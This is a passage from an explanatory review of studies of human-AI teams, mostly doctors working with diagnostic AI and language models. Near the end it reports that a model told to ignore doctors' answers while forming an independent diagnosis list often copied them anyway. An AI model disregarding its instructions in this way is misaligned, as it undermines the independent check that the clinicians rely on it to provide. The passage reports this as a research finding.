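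Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, while the studies of spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions used a real one. Whoever scripts a simulated AI decides which cases it gets wrong, and if people find those cases easy, $r$ will be higher than it would be with a real system. Both studies with a real AI found complementarity, which is encouraging for teams, but the X-ray study had only 288 judgments, and the AI was not the stronger member of the team in either study.

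### Why shared errors limit the gain

A team that chooses between a person's answer and an AI's can't be right when both are wrong, so the overlap in their errors limits how much the team can gain. In the knee study, the radiologists were also wrong on 27% of the AI's errors, close to the 24% expected if the two sets of errors were unrelated. In the colorectal study, the endoscopists were also wrong on 48% of the AI's errors, about twice the 23% expected by chance. A team that always chose correctly when the two disagreed would therefore have scored 87% in the colorectal study and 94.6% in the knee study. The radiologists had more room for improvement and still scored lower than the AI, so low overlap does not guarantee a gain.

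In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) measured how similarly people and machines classify images. They had 145 people and five image-recognition networks sort 1,200 photographs, blurred with four levels of noise, into 16 categories such as bear, boat and oven. A statistical model then combined the answers of two people, two networks, or one of each. The correlation in underlying confidence was about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with around 0.7 between two people or two networks.

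The lower correlation makes a mixed pair more useful. In the model, when two judges are equally good and their signals have correlation $\rho$, combining them strengthens the evidence by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}.$$

With no correlation, the factor is 1.41. It falls to 1.20 at a correlation of 0.4 and to 1.08 at 0.7. At a correlation of 1, the second judge adds nothing.

Steyvers and colleagues used an unusual standard for complementarity, in which a mixed pair had to beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. The standard is sensible because a hospital that can afford to add a doctor to its AI could add a second AI instead. A mixed pair could win even if its network was better than its human member, but only if their accuracy differed by a fairly small amount. Even with no correlation between the two, a large enough gap in accuracy would have kept the mixed pair from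 winning.

The mixed pairs also did better when the model combining their answers took each side's confidence into account. On the noisiest images, a pair was right 64% of the time when the model used the answers alone, and 75% when it also used both sides' confidence and corrected for the categories that each tended to confuse. No person in the experiment saw a network's answer, so these figures show how accurate a good formula could be when combining the two. A person with the final say might gain much less from the combination.

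More recent systems may share more of our mistakes. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5. The correlation between human and model errors was only 0.22 in predicting the results of 43 social-science survey experiments, but 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events and statistics. Telling the model to look for things people had missed, or to take a contrarian view, usually didn't help much. The correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of task and instruction.

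The 0.96 figure probably overstates how alike people and models are. When something unlikely happens, everyone who called it unlikely is wrong in the same direction, however differently they reasoned. The human forecasts were also strangely poor, with a mean squared error of 0.514. Answering 50% to every question would give an error of at most 0.25.

Overlap does further harm if people don't notice it. Suppose a doctor and an AI both think a patient has pneumonia because of the same shadow on an X-ray. The doctor may treat the AI's agreement as new evidence and so count the shadow twice. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) build a mathematical model of someone who makes this mistake. In the model, the person and the AI each see some of the available clues, and overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

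Suppose the person's own clues carry as much information as the person had about the problem beforehand. If the person already has two-thirds of the AI's clues, the formulas give complementarity only when the AI's information is between about 0.67 and 1.11 times as precise as the person's. With a weaker AI, the person would do better to ignore it, and with a stronger one, the AI would do better alone. Once the overlap reaches three-quarters, no AI produces complementarity. A perfectly rational person who knew exactly how much of the AI's evidence was new would avoid the double counting that causes all the losses in this model, and would always gain from seeing the AI's answer.

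### What a fixed rule cannot do

If people override the AI badly, a rule for combining the two answers might seem safer. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) examine what such a rule would need to beat the better of the two. They divide cases into types and assume that the team's average error on each type lies between the person's and the AI's, and that where it lies depends on the weight given to the person.

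In their example, doctors and an AI grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5, and half of the patients are of each type:

| | Doctor's error | AI's error | Weight on doctor | Team's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 patients | 1.15 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.44 |
| Type 2 patients | 0.35 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.45 |

The team beats the AI because it gives the doctor more weight on the patients the doctor judges better. If the doctor had the same weight $k$ on both types, the team's average error would be $0.75k + 0.50(1-k)$, which is never below 0.50. Donahue and colleagues prove that a constant weight can't produce complementarity, and that no weighting can if one side is at least as good as the other on every type of case. Complementarity is still possible when the two sides' errors are correlated. In another of their examples, the doctor and the AI both do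 worse on the same type of patient, but the team's average error is 0.45 because the doctor is nearly perfect on the other type.

Their assumption leaves out an important way to gain, which is that errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If the true value is 100 and the person says 90 while the AI says 110, a plain average is exactly right. Ferrario shows that averages of numerical predictions can beat even the perfect arbiter in this way. So the result about constant weights is not a reason to avoid averaging forecasts or measurements.

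Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove a more surprising limit for yes-or-no questions. They assume that the person and the AI both give calibrated probabilities, meaning that of all the patients to whom a doctor gives a 90% chance of disease, 90% have it. One might expect that following whoever is more confident would then be safe. It isn't, as this invented group of 35 patients shows:

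| Patients | True state | Doctor's probability of disease | AI's probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Ill | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | Healthy | 90% | 40% |
| 3 | Healthy | 40% | 90% |
| 2 | Ill | 40% | 40% |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. The doctor gives 30 patients a 90% chance of being ill, and 27 of them are, and gives the other five a 40% chance, and two of them are. The AI's totals are the same. Each alone judges 30 of the 35 patients correctly. Following whichever is more confident gets only 27 right, because the more confident one is wrong whenever they disagree. Averaging their probabilities also gets 27 right.

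The theorem applies to every fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes or no. Unless the rule always follows the same side, it will do worse in some situation than the less accurate of the two. The only exception is when the other side is completely certain, because a calibrated side that is certain is never wrong; being 95% sure is not enough. Meehl's broken leg is one such exception.

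Peng and colleagues' theorem shows that no rule is safe without records of such patients, but it does not show that teams usually fail. Anyone with records of these patients would notice that disagreement is a sign of health, and a rule based on that would get 33 of the 35 right. Routing can use this kind of record, as a May 2026 test did. A doctor can also do more than compare two percentages, such as looking at the scan again or asking the patient another question, and the theorem does not cover what they learn by doing so.

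### What a study has to report

To test whether a team corrects more of the AI's errors than it introduces, a study needs the AI's answer, the team's final answer and the true answer for every case. Overall accuracy scores for the human, the AI and the team aren't enough to explain why the team did better or worse. A team that scores three points below the AI may have made only a few overrides, most of them wrong, or it may have made hundreds of correct overrides and slightly more wrong ones, and these problems call for different remedies.

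Explaining the result also requires knowing each person's own answer to each case before they see the AI's. Without it, one can't tell how many errors the person and the AI share, how often people abandoned a right answer after seeing the AI's, or how often they rejected a correction. But asking for this answer first may change how people respond to the AI. People who have just given a diagnosis may be reluctant to drop it, which could be part of the reason the radiologists ignored the AI on the knee scans. In a clinic where the AI's marks are on the screen from the start, $w$ might be lower and automation bias higher. A separate group of readers who never see the AI would help show how much the order matters.

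Researchers should also report the counts separately for people with and without the disease, since a team may catch cancers the AI missed but also overturn its correct all-clears. They should say how they scored cases on which the AI gave no clear answer. The mix of cases matters too, because $e$ depends on it. The AI's error rate can be above break-even in a reader study full of difficult scans but well below it in an ordinary clinic, so the same doctors would improve on the AI's accuracy in the study and reduce it in the clinic.

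## What the pooled experiments show

Seven studies, five of them with a simulated AI, are too few to show how teams usually perform. Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Of the 5,126 papers they found, they kept the 74 that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the team. Those papers describe 106 experiments, many of which tried several versions of the AI or several ways of presenting its advice, so the collection contains 370 comparisons.

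The experiments measured performance in different ways, such as the percentage of images classified correctly or the error in predicting a house price. To put the results on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical participant's score lies from the average. If it is 10 points and the team scores 5 points higher than the person alone, g is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

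These values don't translate directly into percentage points. A team that falls three points short has a g of −0.5 if the standard deviation is six points, but only −0.2 if it is 15. So g can show which side did better, and by how much relative to the differences between participants, but not how many more patients would get a wrong diagnosis.

On average, the team did worse than whichever of the person and the AI was better, with a g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). It did better than the person alone by 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74). The supplement to the paper by Vaccaro and colleagues also compares the team with the AI alone:

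| | Comparisons | Team against the better of the two | Team against the person | Team against the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | +0.64 | +0.30 |
| AI better than the person | 249 | −0.54 | +0.74 | −0.53 |
| Person better than the AI | 121 | +0.46 | +0.40 | +2.20 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | +0.65 | +0.22 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | +0.52 | +1.07 |

(The statistical model estimates each column separately, which is why +0.46 and +0.40 differ even though both compare the team with the person.)

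The accuracy argument requires only that the team beat the AI, but the +0.30 at the top of the last column is weak evidence that it does. The figure is not statistically significant, and it is positive only because it includes the 121 comparisons in which the AI was worse than the person, where nobody would think of removing the person. In the other 249, the team did worse than the AI by about half a standard deviation.

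The people in those 249 comparisons still gained a lot from the AI. Taken at face value, the figures put the team's score a little more than halfway from the person's to the AI's. A better AI may therefore make a hospital's doctors more accurate while weakening the case, on accuracy grounds, for letting them make the final decision.

In decision tasks, people choose from a set of options or give a number, as in diagnosing a scan or estimating a risk. In creation tasks, they produce something open-ended, such as a piece of text. Relative to the better member, teams did significantly better on creation tasks than on decision tasks, though the +0.19 for creation tasks is not itself distinguishable from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. Alternatively, the result may only repeat the pattern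 in the rows above it. Teams on creation tasks beat the AI by much more than they beat the person, so the AI was generally the weaker of the two.

### Explanations and confidence displays

Showing people why the AI gave its answer or how confident it was made no significant difference to team performance, though either might be expected to help people decide when to override it. Teams fell short of their better member by 0.25 when the AI explained its answers and by 0.21 when it didn't. The shortfall was 0.12 with confidence displays and 0.29 without them. Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that researchers might do better to work on something else.

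Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, think it is too soon to give up on human-AI teams. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten studies gave such feedback. Teams given explanations but no feedback did worse than their better member by 0.31, while teams given both did better by 0.30.

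An explanation would plausibly be more useful to someone who has learned what mistakes the AI makes, but the +0.30 comes from only 24 comparisons, with a credible interval of −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so those that gave it may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

Feedback might also mainly teach people to defer. In three experiments with case-by-case data, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals to learn from. Deferring would bring the team's accuracy closer to the AI's but not above it. Doctors may also wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out, so they would learn more slowly than experiment participants who are given the answer after every case.

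### Does a stronger AI cause the loss?

The difference between the 249 comparisons and the 121 is far too large to be due to chance. But it doesn't prove that teams fail because the AI is strong, since nobody assigned strong and weak AIs to experiments at random. Team results also varied with the type of data and the type of AI. Teams fell 1.08 short of their better member when working from purely numerical data, but roughly matched it on images. They fell 0.59 short with simpler statistical models, and almost matched the better member with deep learning, the kind of AI used for most image recognition.

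These features probably overlap. A simple model using a table of numbers is similar to Meehl's formulas, which were hard for people to beat. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature in a separate analysis, so they can't tell how much of the loss comes from the AI's lead and how much from the type of data or model. The AI's relative strength also wasn't among the factors they registered in advance.

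Two statistical effects also contribute. First, a person who is less accurate than the AI must be wrong in most of their yes-or-no disagreements. Second, whichever of the two scored higher probably had some luck, so the higher score is a slightly unfair standard for the team.

A direct test would give the same people the same cases with AIs of different accuracy. The hotel-review and bird experiment instead kept the AI's accuracy at 73% and changed the task. The cause affects what would help. If less accurate people are bad at judging when to trust the AI, as Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, training might fix the problem. If a strong AI leaves people too few errors to correct, training would have to make them extremely selective about overriding it.

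### How far the averages carry

The results varied widely. Vaccaro and colleagues report that 97.7% of the variation in how teams did against their better member came from something other than sampling error. That percentage doesn't measure the size of the differences, but they give the variance in their supplement as 1.19. The standard deviation is therefore about 1.1, nearly five times the average shortfall of 0.23.

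If the true effects follow a bell curve with that average and spread, about 42% of them are above zero. A simple count gives a similar figure for decision tasks scored by accuracy, where the team did better than both the person and the AI in 140 of 315 comparisons (44%). For cases in which the AI was better than the person, the bell-curve calculation suggests that the team beat the AI roughly a third of the time.

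That last estimate is very rough. The real spread may not be bell-shaped, and some of it is noise that the analysis doesn't remove. Some experiments tested people on 500 images and others on as few as 15, where a few odd images can change the result. The averages undermine the assumption that adding a person will help by default, though particular teams may well beat a strong AI.

The averages are fairly robust. The main result stays between −0.28 and −0.19 when any one experiment or paper is left out. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign that journals had favoured particular results in comparisons with the better member, but they did find signs of this in comparisons with the person alone, so the +0.64 may be too high.

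Many of the participants were not experts. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, took part in 164 of the 370 comparisons. Their teams fell short of the better member by 0.29, compared with 0.14 for everyone else. The difference wasn't significant, and the other teams still showed no gain. Those teams also included students, so we can't infer from their results how experienced doctors or judges would do.

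A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about other arrangements. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average of +0.22 is too uncertain to mean much. In one of them, by Lee and colleagues (2021), physical therapists reviewed the AI's analysis of a patient and gave it feedback, and the AI then made the assessment. The AI was right 93% of the time with this feedback and 87% without it, while the therapists were right 75% of the time.

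Average accuracy may also be the wrong thing to measure. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, an anonymous referee who read an early draft of the paper argued that people supervise AI in high-stakes work to catch rare and disastrous errors, which barely affect average accuracy. The referee also argued that researchers tend to choose tasks on which AI does well. Vaccaro and colleagues accept in the published paper that a person who prevents such errors may be worth keeping even if the AI is more accurate on average.

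The break-even calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose an AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases and a person catches half of its errors. If all errors are equally bad, the person must wrongly overturn fewer than about one in 2,000 of the AI's correct answers to improve on the AI alone. If each AI error does 100 times as much harm as a wrongly overturned answer, the person can overturn about 5% of the correct answers and still break even. But the referee assumed that supervisors catch rare errors, which also needs evidence.

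### The same question with generative AI

The experiments are also old by the standards of AI. The search period ended only seven months after ChatGPT's release, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of the systems were classifiers, which sort cases into categories, so the results may not apply to people working with current models.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. AI agents search for papers, screen them and extract the numbers, and the analysis updates itself as new studies appear. By 26 October 2026 it contained 1,955 comparisons from 420 peer-reviewed papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier collection. Teams did better than people alone by 0.53 and worse than the better of the person and the AI by 0.35 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The shortfall is larger than in 2024,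 but the two confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference is not evidence that teams have got worse.

The results are strikingly similar given how different the technology was. The evidence for the shortfall is thin, though, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone. The scores also mix accuracy with speed and creative quality. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, which they describe as a sanity check. Because peer review is slow, many of the experiments probably used models that have since been replaced.

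Teams did significantly better relative to their better member when the person and the AI divided up the work, a difference that was not significant in 2024. Experiments in which the AI gave explanations also showed larger gains over the person alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as hypotheses to test, because experiments that share one of these features may also share others that affect the results.

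### Reviews of clinical studies

Three recent reviews cover medicine. In all three, clinicians generally did better with AI than without it, but none found that teams reliably beat AI alone. The reviews probably share some studies, so they shouldn't count as three independent confirmations.

The most favourable-sounding result comes from *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review by Strong, Rogers and colleagues at Oxford (2026). It covered 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, and 121 of them (86%) reported positive findings. This was a scoping review, which maps what researchers have studied without estimating an overall effect. Each study chose its own measure of success, so a positive finding could mean better diagnoses, faster work or clinicians who liked the system. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes an experiment that could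 count as a success without any gain in accuracy. Human-AI teams screening cancer patients for trials were as accurate as people reading the charts by hand, but much faster.

Even the studies that measured accuracy mostly tested whether the AI helped the clinician. Of the 88 studies of diagnosis in the Oxford review, 67 compared clinicians with and without AI, and only 36 of those also reported how the AI did alone. The other 31 couldn't have detected complementarity. A study could also count as positive if the team beat the clinician but did worse than the AI alone. Strong and colleagues warn against reading the 86% as an estimate of how well teams work.

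*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the clinical review that Emanuel and his co-authors cite, looked directly for complementarity in 52 studies. It found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that teams rarely do better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

Liu and colleagues also found that clinicians benefited more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made their own judgment first. This fits the suspicion that the radiologists reading knee scans clung to diagnoses they had already given. But asking for an independent judgment first is a natural safeguard against automation bias, so skipping that step could make the bias worse. If the AI is the better judge, seeing its answer at once may help because people follow it more often. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, perhaps because they followed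 the AI more often or had more room to improve.

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of language models and found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025. Two of these measured diagnostic or interpretive accuracy in a way that allowed pooling. In the pooled result, clinicians with a model were right 1.59 times as often as those without, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, which is so wide that the estimate is nearly useless.

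In two other studies, which scored diagnosis and management together, the gain was 4.88 percentage points (0.65 to 9.12). Wang and colleagues calculate that a new study of the same kind could plausibly find anything from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. The models saved no time on average in the three studies that measured it. They improved the quality of clinical documents, but factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using it did not always outperform it. Because there are so few studies to pool, the individual trials of doctors using language models are more informative than their average.

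## Physicians using language models on written cases

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 trial of 50 American doctors, about half of them still in specialist training. Half the doctors, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 through its ordinary chat window as well as their usual resources, such as Google or the medical reference site UpToDate. The other half had only their usual resources. Everyone had an hour for up to six written cases. Doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

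The vignettes described real patients and came from a collection used in a study of diagnostic software. The collection was never made public, so GPT-4 could not have memorized it. For each patient, the doctor named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, picked the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored each answer out of 19 without knowing who had written it. Twelve points were for the findings for and against, three for naming plausible diagnoses, two for the final diagnosis and two for the next steps. The typical score was about 14 for doctors without GPT-4, 14.5 for doctors with it, and 17.5 for the model alone.

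After adjusting for differences between cases and between doctors, Goh and colleagues estimated the benefit of GPT-4 at 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). They had designed the trial to detect a gain of 8 points, so it could have missed a smaller but still useful one. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without GPT-4 (2 to 30). Subtracting the 2-point benefit gives it a lead of about 14 points over the doctors who used it, which is the relevant evidence against having a human make the final judgment.

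The trial provides much less evidence on whether GPT-4 helped doctors name the right disease. The odds of a correct final diagnosis were 1.4 times as high with GPT-4, but the interval of 0.7 to 2.8 is consistent with anything from moderate harm to a large benefit.

### How much weight the first trial can bear

The study used only six patient cases, which is a very small sample. The model answered each case three times, so its 92% comes from 18 answers, which helps explain the wide interval around its lead. Recruiting more doctors would have done little to narrow it, because they would have judged the same six cases. The researchers also chose cases with several plausible diagnoses and left out very rare diseases, so the result may not hold for those diseases or for simpler complaints such as a sore throat.

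The scoring also rewards thoroughness. A doctor who recognized the disease at once but wrote little about the alternatives would lose many of the 12 points for evidence. Doctors spent about nine minutes on each case, while a language model can write out the evidence for and against three diagnoses in seconds. So part of the model's lead probably reflects more complete answers rather than more correct diagnoses. Completeness still has some value, because a doctor who writes down the evidence against a favourite diagnosis may notice that it is wrong.

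Another objection is that the researchers knew how to use the model and the doctors didn't. Goh and colleagues refined their prompt several times and gave the model the whole case along with the questions. The doctors had no training in writing prompts, and nine of the 25 with access to GPT-4 had used a language model at most once. Doctors who used language models more than once a month gained 5 points from GPT-4, while the others lost half a point, but both estimates are far too uncertain to show that practice helps.

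*A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* tested part of this explanation using chat logs from two randomized trials. It sorted the logs by how much of the case each doctor had given the model. Some doctors pasted in the whole case, some pasted parts, some wrote their own summary and some typed short queries as if using a search engine. No approach was associated with higher scores, which suggests that leaving out case details was not the doctors' main mistake. But the doctors chose their own approach, so the comparison could miss a real benefit of pasting in the whole case if weaker diagnosticians were more likely to do so.

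Finally, the researchers ran the model themselves instead of making it one of the randomized groups. This matters little, because randomization is meant to make groups of people comparable, and the model answered the same cases for the same graders. A more realistic worry is that graders recognize a chatbot's prose and mark it generously. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) checked for this in a later experiment by asking two graders to guess whether a person or an AI had written each list of diagnoses. One answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

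A model's score also applies only to the version tested. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* describes a vignette on which ChatGPT gave consistent advice up to August 2023. By May 2024, it sometimes suggested a stress test within two or three days instead of the expected answer, which was to send the patient to the emergency department.

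### Choosing what to do next

Many of the same researchers ran a second trial on management, which means choosing tests and treatments once a doctor has some idea of the problem. These choices often have no single right answer. For example, a patient with a two-centimetre spot on the lung may need an immediate biopsy if they are unlikely to come back, but only repeat scans if they have a short life expectancy. A doctor's judgment might therefore matter more in management than in diagnosis.

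In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh, Gallo, Strong and colleagues randomly assigned 92 doctors to work with or without GPT-4 on five cases, again in an hour. The cases unfolded in stages, and doctors couldn't change earlier answers when new information arrived. For each case, a panel of five experts had listed acceptable answers and the points each would earn. The lists were so comprehensive that a score of 40% does not mean a doctor failed.

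Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and doctors without it 35.7%, an adjusted gain of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). The model alone scored 43.7%. Doctors who used it therefore did about as well as the model alone, although the interval for the difference runs from 9 points worse to 7 points better. The model's lead over unaided doctors was smaller than in the diagnostic trial, at about 7 points, and fell just short of statistical significance.

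Some of the doctors' gain came from writing longer answers, which earned more points. Adjusting for length cut the benefit of GPT-4 to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7). Doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case, but the gain was still 5.4 points after adjusting for time.

The scoring may have hidden part of what the doctors contributed. Graders gave points for good suggestions but took none away for bad ones, so a doctor who deleted a dangerous recommendation from the model's answer would have earned nothing for it. Yet catching dangerous advice is one of the main reasons people give for keeping a doctor in charge. One reviewer separately rated how likely each response was to cause harm. The reviewer rated the likelihood "high" for 4.2% of responses from doctors with GPT-4 and 2.9% from doctors without it, and "medium" for 8.5% and 11.4%, respectively. These figures suggest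 that GPT-4 didn't make doctors much safer or much more dangerous. They don't show whether doctors made GPT-4 safer, because that would require the same ratings for the model's own answers.

### A model designed to work with doctors

Doctors may benefit more from a language model designed for collaboration than from an ordinary chat window. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for working with a doctor. The model analysed the case, listed its diagnoses beside the doctor's in a table, pointed out where they differed and criticized each diagnosis. The doctor could then discuss the case with it before giving a final answer.

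Seventy doctors tried this system in the winter of 2024–25, using the same six vignettes and 19-point scale as the first trial. Twenty-seven were randomly assigned to see the model's analysis before giving an answer. The other 43 answered first, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and then kept or revised those answers.

Doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%. The model alone averaged 87%. (The paper's abstract gives 90%, apparently from the median of 89.5%.) The baseline for doctors without AI was 75%, almost the same as in the first trial. The overall difference between the two orders was not significant, though doctors who saw the model first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

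The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who later saw the model's analysis, not from a separate group. Their improvement to 82% therefore includes any gain from looking at the case again. A group that reconsidered its answers without AI would have separated that gain from the effect of the model's analysis. The 85% doesn't include such a gain, since it comes from different doctors who answered only once.

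Among doctors who answered before seeing the model's analysis, about half of the gain came from the final diagnosis and next steps, which make up only four of the 19 points, so the benefit did not come only from adding more evidence to their answers. Their score on these four points rose in 52 cases after they saw the analysis and fell in 12.

This trial also addresses most of the complaint about expert prompting. To measure the model alone, Everett and colleagues graded 30 of the analyses it had produced for doctors in the group that saw its analysis first. Those doctors therefore saw answers that scored about 87% and submitted answers that scored 85%. The 87% may slightly understate the model's performance, because the model proposed seven next steps without ranking them and the graders counted only the first three.

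Everett and colleagues credit the design of the system for the doctors' much better results than in the first trial. They may be right, but several other things had changed. Only six of the 70 doctors had never used generative AI, and a member of the research team showed everyone how to paste in the case. The table comparing the two sets of diagnoses seems an unlikely cause, because doctors who saw the model's analysis first could choose whether to open the table, and they did at least as well as doctors who got it automatically.

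The AI's second opinion was not always independent of the doctor's. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases, half from each group. When the model had received the doctor's answers along with the case, its supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in the other group. The model had been instructed to ignore the doctor's answers while generating its own list, but it evidently didn't always do so. When an AI picks up the doctor's mistakes in this way, their errors overlap more and the AI is less able to correct the doctor.

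Doctors sometimes corrected the model too. In one case, its output described a patient as having a fever, and a doctor objected that the vignette didn't say so. The patient felt feverish but had a temperature of 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. The model's reply accepted the correction. A final human judge is supposed to catch such errors, but Everett and colleagues don't report how often doctors did so or how often they objected to something that was right.

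### When the doctors could see more than the model

A larger study, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), tested an early version of Google's AMIE on 302 much harder cases, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as diagnostic puzzles with confirmed answers. Two of the study's 20 internal medicine specialists read each case, and both first listed up to ten possible diagnoses without help. One then revised the list using search engines and other standard resources, while the other could also use AMIE.

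The table counts the cases in which the correct diagnosis was somewhere on the list. The starting figures are calculated from the final percentages and the numbers of cases gained and lost.

| | Before help | Gained | Lost | After help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors with search | 109 (36%) | 37 | 12 | 134 (44%) |
| Doctors with AMIE | 94 (31%) | 73 | 11 | 156 (52%) |

AMIE alone listed the correct diagnosis in 177 cases (59%). It helped the doctors a great deal, and considerably more than search did, but doctors using it still missed the diagnosis in 21 more cases than AMIE alone did.

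Copying AMIE's reply should have brought the doctors close to 59%, because they could list ten diagnoses and the suggested opening question asked AMIE for ten. Instead, they typically listed eight, and must sometimes have left out the right diagnosis after AMIE had suggested it. The doctors also saw the scans and tables of laboratory results, while AMIE read only the text. According to Meehl's broken-leg argument, this is the situation in which a human should be most useful, yet whatever the doctors gained from the images did not make up for the good suggestions they rejected.

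AMIE helped doctors less with choosing the most likely diagnosis. The correct diagnosis came first on 25% of the lists from doctors using AMIE, 24% of those from doctors using search and 29% of AMIE's own. A long list of possibilities is useful for choosing tests, but a doctor eventually has to choose a diagnosis to treat.

Because the journal had published the cases, some may have been in AMIE's training data. On the 56 cases with no sign of this, AMIE's lead over the doctors who used it shrank from 7 points to 3 for the full list but grew from 4 points to 11 for the first diagnosis. With so few cases, neither change means much. Google's parent company funded the study and employed everyone who wrote it.

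### Stronger models, but no doctors using them

Brodeur and colleagues gave the cases from both GPT-4 trials to o1-preview, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024. On the six diagnostic vignettes it scored 97%, which was not significantly better than GPT-4. On the five management cases the difference was enormous:

| | Median score on the management cases |
|---|---|
| Doctors with normal resources | 34% |
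| Doctors with GPT-4 | 41% |
| GPT-4 alone | 42% |
| o1-preview alone | 89% |

The doctors in the management trial scored about the same as the model they were using, but OpenAI's next generation, o1-preview, more than doubled that model's score. Different graders marked the new answers and may have been more generous, but generosity seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points. The comparison is still unfair to human-AI teams, because no one in the study worked with o1-preview.

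Brodeur and colleagues also tested the related o1 model on 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. The model and two senior doctors each listed possible diagnoses based on the text of each patient's record as it stood at three points in the visit. Two other doctors then judged whether each list included the right diagnosis or something very close.

| | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
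|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 82% | 79% | 70% |

The experiment used unedited records, so its result is better evidence about hospital work than a score on vignettes. But the two doctors, like the model, worked only from text. They couldn't see how ill the patient looked or ask questions, and the notes already included what the nurses and doctors on duty had noticed. The model's lead over the first doctor fell from 12 points on arrival to 3 on admission, so it was largest when the least information was available.

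The model's lead varied by task. Using a set of teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues measured what share of the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss appeared on each initial list. The median for o1-preview was 92%, which was not significantly higher than for GPT-4 or for doctors. This bears on the argument that people should supervise AI to prevent rare disasters, because missing a dangerous diagnosis is the kind of error they would most need to catch.

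In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 vignettes. The models did worst at listing the possible diagnoses and better at choosing a final one and managing the patient. Doctors might therefore help most early in a case, but the models could still be better than doctors at listing diagnoses. Finding out would require testing doctors and models together.

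Microsoft compared its diagnostic orchestrator, a system that coordinates language models to work through a case, with doctors working unaided. This study, too, had no arm in which doctors worked with the AI, so it is evidence that AI can beat a doctor but doesn't show whether a doctor would improve the AI's diagnoses.

### Letting the model answer last

One study suggests that doctors can make a model more accurate by giving it advice instead of judging its answer. Lam, Calvo Latorre, Yiu and colleagues published it in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, and HealthManagement.org summarizes it in *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions*. The researchers gave five language models 35 consecutive case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. Doctors in specialist training listed their diagnoses, then revised them after seeing the list from the best model, OpenAI's o1. As in most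 of the other studies, the doctors improved.

The researchers then reversed the roles and showed the doctors' lists to the models. A model given several doctors' combined lists put the correct diagnosis first more often than it had alone, and more often included it somewhere on its list. This counts as a human-AI team by the definition used here.

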